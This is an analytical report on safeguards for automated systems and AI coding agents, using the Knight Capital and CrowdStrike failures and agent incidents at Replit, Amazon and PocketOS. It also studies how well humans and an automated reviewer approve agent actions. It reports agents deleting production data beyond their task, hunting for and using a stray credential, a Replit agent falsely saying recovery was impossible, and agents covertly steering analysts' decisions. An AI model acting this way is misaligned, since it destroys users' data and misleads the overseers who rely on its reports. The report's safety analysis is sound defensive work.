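| Requirement | What Knight had on 1 August 2012 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Block orders that would take the firm over its capital limit | Limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could block an order | Violation |
| Block erroneous and duplicate orders | Checks on orders going into the router, but inadequate checks on orders leaving it | Violation |
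| Keep the controls under the firm's own control | Its own controls, which were too weak | No violation charged |
| Keep a written description of the controls | A document that was incomplete and partly inaccurate | Violation |
| Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not consider whether the router could malfunction | Violation |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply | Violation |

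The lack of an enforced capital limit probably cost Knight the most. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight's purchases and short sales came to about $6.65 billion. If they accumulated evenly over the 45 minutes, they passed $2 million within the first second. The account also held positions from other sources, so a working limit might have needed to be higher. At the same even pace, a limit a hundred times higher would still have stopped the router in under a minute and a half, before anyone had identified Power Peg as the cause.

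Knight relied instead on a screen that showed positions after the trades had happened. The screen did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It raised no alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic cut-off for certain strategies, so the firm knew how to build one.

According to the SEC, the word "processes" in the certificate signed by Knight Capital's chief executive was a drafting error that he did not notice, and he believed he was certifying that the controls complied. Better wording would not have helped, because the controls did not comply. The compliance department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking which ones were missing. An accountable owner who signs after such a review accepts responsibility for risks that nobody has looked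 for.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million the following Monday. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too.

Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so it can't have added much to Knight's reasons for avoiding a repeat. The main requirements had been in force for a year before the accident, and a penalty during that time might have done more good.

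A limit also needs to be set at a reasonable level, and changes to it need to be controlled. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reports that examiners still find firms with unreasonable limits, and firms without proper procedures for approving temporary increases and restoring the original limit afterwards. FINRA recommends "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright, and also describes "soft" blocks, which hold an order until a member of staff reviews it and records a reason for releasing it. A soft block is a form of prior approval, so only a hard block would have been fast enough for Knight.

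### Seventy-eight minutes at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new software code in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It did not stage its Rapid Response Content updates, which contained data on the patterns of behaviour the sensor should look for. Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president at CrowdStrike, told Congress that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each one to all customers in one session. He also said that they had not received the same level of quality assurance as code, according to IT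 Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024).

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty data update. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the 21 input fields defined for this type of update and the 20 values the sensor's code supplied. Earlier updates had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The new update required a specific match in that field. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

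Several layers of testing had missed the mismatch because none of them made the sensor use a 21st value. The 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test in March had passed, and four earlier updates of this type had worked on customers' machines. A program called the Content Validator checked each update before release, but it assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 values. Running each new update through the part of the sensor that reads it would have exposed the fault, but CrowdStrike did not do this.

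Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*, 2024). According to Vumetric's news digest *Post-CrowdStrike, Microsoft to discourage use of kernel drivers by security tools* (2024), Microsoft based this figure on crash reports that customers had shared and later conceded that it was almost certainly too low.

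The outage affected only a small share of the world's computers, but because CrowdStrike's customers are organisations, it grounded flights, cancelled surgery and disrupted emergency phone lines. At the congressional hearing (transcript: House Homeland Security Committee, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025), the senior Democrat, Eric Swalwell, cited the insurance company Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

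The committee's chairman also asked whether AI had decided to launch the update. "AI was not responsible for making any decision in that process," Meyers replied, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024). The company carried out such releases many times a day as standard procedure.

### Why withdrawing the update did not repair the machines

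CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Machines that connected later were safe, but those that had already crashed stayed broken, for reasons that can be inferred from the company's two reports. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the sensor stores its updates on disk. Its kernel component loads early in start-up to catch malicious software that also starts early. A crashed machine could therefore restart, read the same bad file and crash again before downloading the replacement.

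Some administrators restarted machines up to 15 times, hoping the corrected file would arrive before the faulty one crashed them again, according to Borncity's *Microsoft's analysis of the CrowdStrike incident and recommendations*. If that failed, someone had to delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July, three days after the crash.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, within the normal weekly variation. These percentages make the recovery look faster than it was, because they include machines that never crashed. For example, if a third of all sensors had gone down, 97% online would still leave about one in eleven of the crashed machines offline after five days.

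Although CrowdStrike could withdraw the file within minutes of deciding to, the effects of the release were not reversible, because nobody knew beforehand how long repairs would take or what they would cost. Anyone who calls an automated change reversible should be able to explain how they would undo it on a machine that no longer starts.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the fault in several places. It now checks the number of fields when it builds the sensor, and it added a check in the sensor itself to stop reads past the end of the list. It also tests every field with something other than a wildcard, and tests every new data update before release. Any one of these changes might have prevented the outage, but they mostly guard against similar mistakes.

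Staged release offers wider protection because it limits the damage from faults nobody has thought to test for. CrowdStrike now releases data updates in stages too, pausing after each stage to look for crashes and other problems. It can reverse an update at any step, and customers can choose when and where they receive it. When a congresswoman asked what else the company had changed besides testing and phased release, Meyers answered, "That is the primary change that we've made."

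A year later, CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO* reported that the sensor could also detect repeated crashes and switch the machine into safe mode, a minimal way of running Windows, which directly addresses the repair problem. The evidence for all these improvements comes mainly from CrowdStrike, so it is more reliable about what the company built than about how well it works.

Staged release and automatic recovery were in use before 2024. Swalwell pointed out that the security firm Symantec had crashed customers' machines with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates incrementally and building a way to restore a machine automatically to a working state.

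### A limit for one, a small first group for the other

Knight had no effective limit and no agreed way to stop. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. CrowdStrike stopped its update fairly quickly, but this helped little because each machine could crash soon after receiving the file. If it had first sent the update to 1% of its machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, assuming that the group was typical and that someone was watching it.

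CrowdStrike released this update to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have done its customers very little harm. The usual argument against waiting, that attackers use the time, can be a good one when a security update blocks an attack already under way. But the company had a single fast procedure for all its data updates, urgent or not.

Staged release is not enough by itself. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the orders that would exercise the code did not arrive until 1 August, so the early servers looked healthy only because they had not yet run it. Nobody confirmed that the last stage was complete either. A first group is informative only if it does the real job and somebody checks the result before the next group begins.

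### What changes when the software is an agent

Much of this applies to agents. A hard limit works even if nobody predicted the fault, so it is as useful against a misread invoice as against a forgotten function. It must sit outside the software it restrains and block an action before it happens. Staff also need to know when to disconnect a system without first diagnosing it, and the SEC faulted Knight for not giving its staff that guidance. Nobody at Knight had a duty to read the 97 emails that served as a log.

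AI agents have a close equivalent to CrowdStrike's distinction between code and data. A company may test a new version of an agent for weeks and then let someone edit its written instructions in an afternoon. If a thousand copies of the agent share those instructions, the edit reaches all of them at once, as the faulty data update did. The company should roll out the edit in stages, like any other release.

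However, staged release gives weaker evidence about an agent than about an update like CrowdStrike's. CrowdStrike's fault was repeatable, so almost any group of ordinary Windows machines would have revealed it. An agent may behave well on one machine and badly on the next because it finds something different there. Suppose an agent installing a patch does something harmful on one machine in 1,000. A first group of 50 machines would show no problem about 95% of the time, and the agent would then damage about ten machines in a fleet of 10,000. Larger groups and longer waits help, but rare mistakes can still go undetected, so the agent also needs a limit on what it can do to each machine.

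The biggest difference is that an agent chooses actions that nobody listed in advance. Knight's router could do a lot of harm, but only by sending orders, so a limit on orders would have covered everything it could do. When blocked, the invoice agent may try something else. If an $8,000 payment exceeds its $5,000 limit, the agent might split it into two payments that each pass. The daily limit on total payments would still cap the damage, but no payment limit would stop the agent from editing the purchase order if that seemed the quickest way to clear a mismatched invoice.

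Limits therefore work for agents only alongside least privilege. The company has to restrict the agent to a short list of actions, set a limit for each and block everything else by default. If the company gives the invoice agent a general database login to save time, the agent can delete any number of records even though its payments are limited to $200,000 a day.

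## Coding agents that deleted production data

A coding agent writes software, runs commands and often changes the systems the software runs on. Developers normally keep production, the live version that customers use, separate from development and staging, which are copies for building and testing. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent working on a smaller task deleted part of production. Customers who lost data wrote the fullest accounts of two of the incidents. The sources for the third are what Amazon employees told a newspaper and Amazon's rebuttal.

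### Replit and the code freeze

Replit sells a platform on which people build apps by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days using Replit to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr says the agent received eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

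During the freeze, the agent ran the command "npm run db:push", which wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts and screenshots, which include the agent's admission. In projects of this kind, the command usually updates a database's structure to match the code. It doesn't contain the word "delete", so a filter for that word would have missed it.

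SaaStr had assumed the app kept test and live data in separate databases. It had only one, so the agent's development work ran directly on the live records.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database, but he found that the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollbacks that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he now knew about AI, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

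### Thirteen hours at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had suffered an outage in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Four people familiar with the matter said that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the set-up the software runs in, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but none was required in this case.

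Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customers had asked about it. Amazon called it brief without giving a duration, and neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment. Neither account mentions lost customer data.

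The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident, which employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote in its rebuttal that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder reported in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*) that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging. The agent, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

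To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that software uses as a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request that deleted the production database in nine seconds. The backups that Railway kept with the volume seemed to have been deleted too.

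The next morning, customers came to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. Railway says it eventually recovered everything (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

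### Five questions about each incident

| Question | Replit, July 2025 | Amazon, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the agent meant to do? | Build a front end for a contacts database, then change nothing during the freeze | Resolve an issue in a cost-reporting service | Complete a routine task in staging |
| What did its credentials allow? | Changing or deleting the app's only database | Whatever the engineer's role allowed, including deleting the environment | Deleting any volume in the account, using a token it found |
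| Could anyone have stopped it in time? | No. Nothing enforced the freeze. | Yes, if Amazon had required the usual second approval | No. Railway carried out the request at once. |
| Could the damage be undone? | Yes, by a rollback that the agent had said was impossible | Yes, after a reported 13 hours | Yes, but only with Railway's help and after more than a day |
| Who accepted responsibility? | Replit's chief executive. SaaStr admitted a wrong assumption. | Amazon blamed user error and a misconfigured role | Railway accepted part of it. Crane blamed Railway and Cursor. |

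### An instruction is not an enforced limit

Both Lemkin and Crane had given their agents written rules against this sort of action, but the agents' credentials allowed it. The model takes in such rules as text, along with the task, the code and any error messages, and they make some actions less likely. An enforced limit relies on separate software, such as a database that checks what each login may do and refuses any other command, whatever instructions the model has received.

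Suppose an agent obeys a ban on deletion 999 times out of 1,000 when deletion looks like a useful shortcut. Over 1,000 such occasions, the chance of at least one breach is about 63%. Lemkin's eleven warnings may have made a breach less likely, but the database would have accepted the command however many warnings he gave the agent.

Written rules also have gaps. The rule that Crane's agent quoted back to him banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command. Most engineers would see that the rule's purpose covers a production database, but the agent made that connection only afterwards, when Crane asked it to explain itself and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but an agent's account of itself is weak evidence. Replit's agent was just as fluent when it wrongly said that the data could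 not be recovered.

The Amazon case fits this pattern less closely, because no published account mentions an instruction against deleting anything. Instead, nobody enforced the usual practice of getting a second approval. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

Even an enforced limit covers only the credentials it applies to. Nobody had given Crane's agent the domain token for its task. In practice, an agent can use any working credential it finds on the machine, so a company that checks only the login it issued will underestimate what the agent can do.

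The limit also needs to sit outside the agent's software. Crane cites a December 2025 incident involving Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to prevent changes until the user approves them. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent then ran more commands. A Cursor employee publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its restrictions. A limit enforced by the database would still block the command if the agent's software had such a bug.

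### What would have prevented or repaired the damage

Separate production credentials would have prevented the Replit deletion, because the agent's command would have reached only a test database. Within days, Replit began rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases, and it now restricts the agent to the development database by default. At Amazon, a role without permission to delete the production environment would have blocked Kiro's plan, and the engineer would have had to ask someone else or find a less destructive fix.

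PocketOS is a harder case. Crane says that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some tied to one project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. As he describes them, though, project tokens restrict where they work but not which operations they permit. If the domains belonged to production services, as seems likely, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production volume. Keeping any token that worked in production off the machine where the staging agent ran would have been safer. The Daily WTF criticises PocketOS for storing the token in the code at all. Tokens that an organisation can restrict to one task would address the problem more directly.

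A protected backup is one that everyday credentials cannot delete. A daily copy held under a separate account would have limited PocketOS's loss to a day of bookings at most and spared it from restoring three-month-old data. Lemkin already had a usable backup, but he needed to learn that from a more reliable source than the agent that had just deleted the data. Backups would probably have helped Amazon less, because nobody reported lost data there and the harm was the downtime.

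Railway also keeps emergency copies at another site, and Abdelwahab says it does so whether or not the customer has set up backups. Relying on these copies is risky. After the PocketOS recovery, another customer accidentally erased the contents of a production database that had no backup of its own, and had to ask Railway's engineers to check for an emergency copy (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). A deletion is not reversible if recovery depends on a favour from the vendor, because nobody knows how long that recovery will take or what it will cost.

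Delayed deletion would have helped PocketOS most. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions people requested through its website, but it carried out requests from software immediately. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the loss, so he could have cancelled a delayed deletion long before it became final. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request and also delays deletion of the backups. At Amazon, a similar delay could have shortened the outage if the old environment had stayed intact and ready to switch back on.

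A delay of this kind would not have protected against the Replit command, which changed a database's contents without deleting the database itself. Undoing such a change requires a way to restore the data to an earlier point in time. Replit's *Data recovery* now offers this for production databases, with seven days of history on its Core plan.

Replit also promised a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything, though SaaStr doubts that this is a true code freeze. Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access.

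### User error or AI error

Amazon told the Financial Times that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error, but objected that in this case an agent had made it.

The PocketOS deletion was both an AI failure and an access failure, because either replacing the agent with an ordinary script or removing the token would have prevented it. A script would have stopped at the credential mismatch and reported an error, because it would have had no command to search other files for a password. Without the token, the agent would have looked for a way to delete the volume and failed.

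Describing these incidents as access failures leads to more dependable fixes than describing them as AI failures. Narrow permissions protect against careless engineers, faulty scripts and intruders as well as agents, and people can apply them without understanding the model. Describing the incidents as AI failures can suggest switching to a more reliable model, which would make such deletions rarer, but the token would still allow them. Crane was already paying for what he considered the best model available.

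Many engineers have permissions that would let them destroy a production system. Companies tolerate this because an engineer will very rarely delete one to fix a minor fault. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about Railway, whose human users know that production and staging mean different things even when the software treats them alike. An agent with an engineer's permissions does not reliably have the same judgement, which makes these incidents more than ordinary access failures. Companies therefore need to give agents narrower permissions than the people they work for. They should also test agents on tasks where deletion looks like a shortcut, and check an agent's account of the damage against another source.

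Some AI failures involve no excess access. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website crashed after an agent took inaccurate advice from an old wiki. If an engineer acted on that advice with their own login, restricting the agent's credentials would not have helped.

"User error" also leaves open which user was at fault. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up the role that gave it such broad permissions, and a single engineer could not have made peer review mandatory across AWS. Blaming that engineer for the permissions and the lack of mandatory review would create the moral crumple zone that Elish described. Amazon's wording about one of the retail incidents in March 2026 was fairer because it acknowledged that the company's own systems had let a team's mistake do more damage than it should have, according to Fortune (2026).

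Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, as NDTV reported. This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, since Masad publicly explained what had happened and Replit bore a small cost.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check that, an outsider would need to know how many changes agents and people each made and how many of those changes did harm. Neither the Financial Times report nor Amazon's rebuttal gives those numbers. Public incidents can't supply them either, because there is no public record of the data losses that companies quietly repair or of the many agent sessions in which nothing goes wrong. The Replit and PocketOS deletions became known because the founders posted about them, and the Kiro outage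 because employees spoke to a reporter two months later.

Even a company's internal count may depend on who compiles it. An internal document for an Amazon meeting about the retail outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Fortune, citing CNBC, reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

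## Human approval of agent actions in Claude Code

After the Kiro outage, Amazon required a second person to approve access to production. This safeguard works only if that person examines the request. Some of the most detailed evidence on whether people do so comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for its first year or so relied mainly on its users to approve its actions.

Claude Code works in a developer's terminal or code editor, where it reads and changes files and runs commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original default, which required the developer's approval for every file the agent wrote and every command it ran. The developer could approve an action once or allow it from then on. A long task could involve dozens or hundreds of these decisions, usually while the developer was trying to think about something else.

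Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many users also avoided the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

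### From asking the user to automated review

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Routine steps, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, go ahead without review. For riskier actions, the reviewing model judges what the action would do and whether the user's request covers it. If it blocks the action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is still prior approval, but it usually comes from software, without a person seeing the action. The behaviours Anthropic designed the reviewer to stop include searching for stray credentials, which the agent at PocketOS did.

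Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in then, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* says that from version 2.1.283 auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, regardless of plan.

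### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to the March post and 97% according to the August post. Neither post gives the sample or the period, so the rise could reflect a change in the mix of requests and does not show that users became more careless.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, which is more than the users did. A user who approves 97% rejects 30 requests in 1,000, and the dangerous one may or may not be among them. Testing whether people review properly requires showing them a command already known to be dangerous.

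### A test with 1,053 dangerous commands

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with the dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

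The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change.

Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but careless testers may also have been overrepresented among those who reached the fiftieth prompt, because testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts. Randomising when the dangerous command appeared would help to separate the two explanations, but Anthropic does not say whether it did this.

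At these rates, 1,000 dangerous commands would turn out as follows.

| Who reviews the commands | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| People, average over all sessions | 136 | 864 |
| People, early in a session | about 170 | about 830 |
| People, after 50 or more prompts | about 50 | about 950 |
| Automated reviewer | 890 | 110 |
| Both, where either can block | 896 | 104 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's command-by-command comparison of the two reviewers. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Both reviewers therefore blocked the same 137 commands and missed the same 110, out of 1,053.

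Multiplying the two miss rates doesn't give the right figure for that row, because the testers were worse at catching the commands that auto mode missed. They caught about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed, presumably because some commands look harmless to both. Multiplying 86.4% by 11% gives 9.5%, or 95 commands in 1,000, which is too low.

Multiplying the miss rates produces only a small error here because people caught so little. Suppose two much better reviewers each miss 100 of the 1,000 commands they should catch. Multiplying their miss rates gives 10 commands that get past both, but if half of each reviewer's misses are the same commands, 50 will. A person may also change how carefully they look when they know about the other reviewer. Anthropic's comparison could not measure this because it tested the two separately.

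It also matters who has the final say. If people could overrule every automated block, and did so as often as the testers approved those same commands, about 870 of the 1,000 would get through, slightly more than with people alone. People would probably be more careful if they were warned that the automated reviewer had blocked a command, but a human override does not necessarily add protection.

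### False alarms and subtler mistakes

The 89% means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic's August post does not give a false-alarm rate for the test. The March post reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or about 40, in a sample of 10,000 real ones by Anthropic's staff. After a false alarm, the agent can usually just try another approach.

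Even so, most blocks could be false alarms. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would block about nine of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. A developer who checked the blocks would find that about four in five were mistaken, and might get into the habit of overruling them.

The test also used clearly dangerous commands, but in real use, whether a command is a mistake often depends on what the user meant. Deleting old copies of some code, for example, may be what the user asked for, or it may destroy a colleague's work. In March, Anthropic tried the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having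 consented.

According to the March post, auto mode is a large improvement for someone who has switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action carefully. The test's 13.6% comes from paid testers reviewing prompts in an artificial project, and an engineer guarding her own company's database may do much better.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from customers who had agreed to such analysis. It had a model grade the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not show how often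 such harm occurs in ordinary sessions.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes. Outside firms also attacked the system, but the comparison with human reviewers comes only from Anthropic.

### What other researchers have found

Independent evidence supports the idea of approval fatigue but suggests that people are better reviewers than that idea implies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of agent actions involving tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action individually, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules in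 advance for which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about.

The group that wrote rules did worst, letting through 148 of its 245 overreaching actions, or about 60%. Individual approval blocked 20 percentage points more of these actions than written rules did, and automated review blocked 14.5 points more. The gap between individual approval and automated review is small enough to be chance.

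People approving actions individually blocked roughly 60% of the bad ones in Yan's study, against 13.6% in Anthropic's. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused, so refusing was routine. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a long run of harmless ones, which is closer to a developer's working day. Designers of approval steps should therefore consider how rare bad requests are as well as the total number of requests.

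Although participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 written rules, the rules failed. People approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions themselves when the request came. An "ask me" rule postpones the decision to a moment when the person may give it less thought.

Prompts can also be too unclear to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let everything run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. Better wording might help in those 31 cases, but users who let everything run would first have to be persuaded to read prompts.

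Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people also approve when they are tired or short of time. On that view, a "don't ask again" button risks turning one hurried click into lasting permission.

None of these studies measured the decline that Anthropic reports over a long session. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, offers it only as a hypothesis to test. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending the reviewer every action can be less safe than sending fewer. The result depends on how quickly the modelled reviewer tires, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is in practice.

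### Reviewing the plan

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the code and writes out what it intends to do, and by default it cannot edit anything until the user approves the plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for individual actions.

A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes the whole task in ordinary language, before the agent has done any work that a refusal would waste. A command to rebuild a database, for example, makes sense only to someone who remembers why the agent proposed it. This difference suggests that people's attention is better spent on a few decisions about goals and scope than on hundreds about single steps.

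The 39% does not show that people catch dangerous plans. Many rejections are probably requests for a different design, since choosing "keep planning" is a normal way to improve a draft. Nobody has published a version of the 1,053-command test that uses plans with a harmful step hidden in each.

People who review a plan may also be less independent than they feel. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The researchers had secretly instructed each agent to favour one of two reasonable options at each of four decisions. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Yet 52% of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement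 more than the agent's. The analysts did nothing wrong by agreeing, since both options were reasonable, but the result suggests that a persuasive plan could lead a reviewer to approve a poor choice.

A plan also cannot cover what the agent decides to do later. At PocketOS, the user could have approved a sensible plan that morning without preventing the deletion. Plan approval therefore needs to be combined with enforced limits on what the agent can do when the plan goes wrong. Claude Code supports this with "deny" rules, which block named actions in every mode, and "ask" rules, which require a person to approve named actions even in auto mode.

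### When only the automated reviewer said yes

Suppose a developer leaves Claude Code working in auto mode, and it deletes a table of customer records. The automated reviewer allowed the command, and no person saw it. Neither the reviewer nor the agent can be held accountable, because both are software.

Anthropic's documentation does not settle who is responsible for Claude Code's actions in auto mode. In August 2026 Anthropic told users on its security page that they were "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". On the same page, it explained that in auto mode a separate model reviews actions "instead of you", which leaves the user nothing to approve. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Responsibility is clearer when users switch off all permission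 checks, because Anthropic first makes them accept responsibility for the agent's actions in a dialog box.

Blaming the developer for failing to catch the command would make her a moral crumple zone, since she had no chance to catch it. She can still answer for the task she set and for starting it on a machine that held production credentials. The accountable owner should answer for allowing auto mode on that system, especially as Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Anthropic should answer for how well the reviewer works and for making it the default, although a customer may have little power to question Anthropic beyond the contract. Their legal obligations are a separate matter.

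The old arrangement only made accountability look clearer. If the developer had approved her sixtieth prompt of the day, the log would have recorded a human decision. But going by the test's figures, a person at that stage approves about 19 in 20 dangerous commands.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions at companies on the Team plan, unless an administrator or user had already chosen another mode. A company that had relied on its developers to approve each command could lose that safeguard without anyone there deciding to give it up. Administrators can set a different starting mode for everyone, but developers can still switch to auto mode during a session unless the administrator disables it. An accountable owner who wants a person to approve changes to a production system has to enforce that in the settings, and check them again when the vendor updates the product.

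## Credentials that record who delegated what to an agent

A company that limits who may change production systems also needs to know afterwards whether a person or an agent made a given change. It often cannot tell, because the agent uses an employee's login.

Suppose Maria, a clerk in accounts payable, runs the invoice agent on her own computer and lets it use her account. The payment system records that "maria.lopez" paid a supplier $4,800 at 14:02. Maria may have made the payment herself, or the agent may have made it, either as part of its job or because someone hid an instruction in an invoice. The log entry would be the same in all three cases, so Maria could blame the agent for her own mistake, and her manager could blame her for a payment she never saw.

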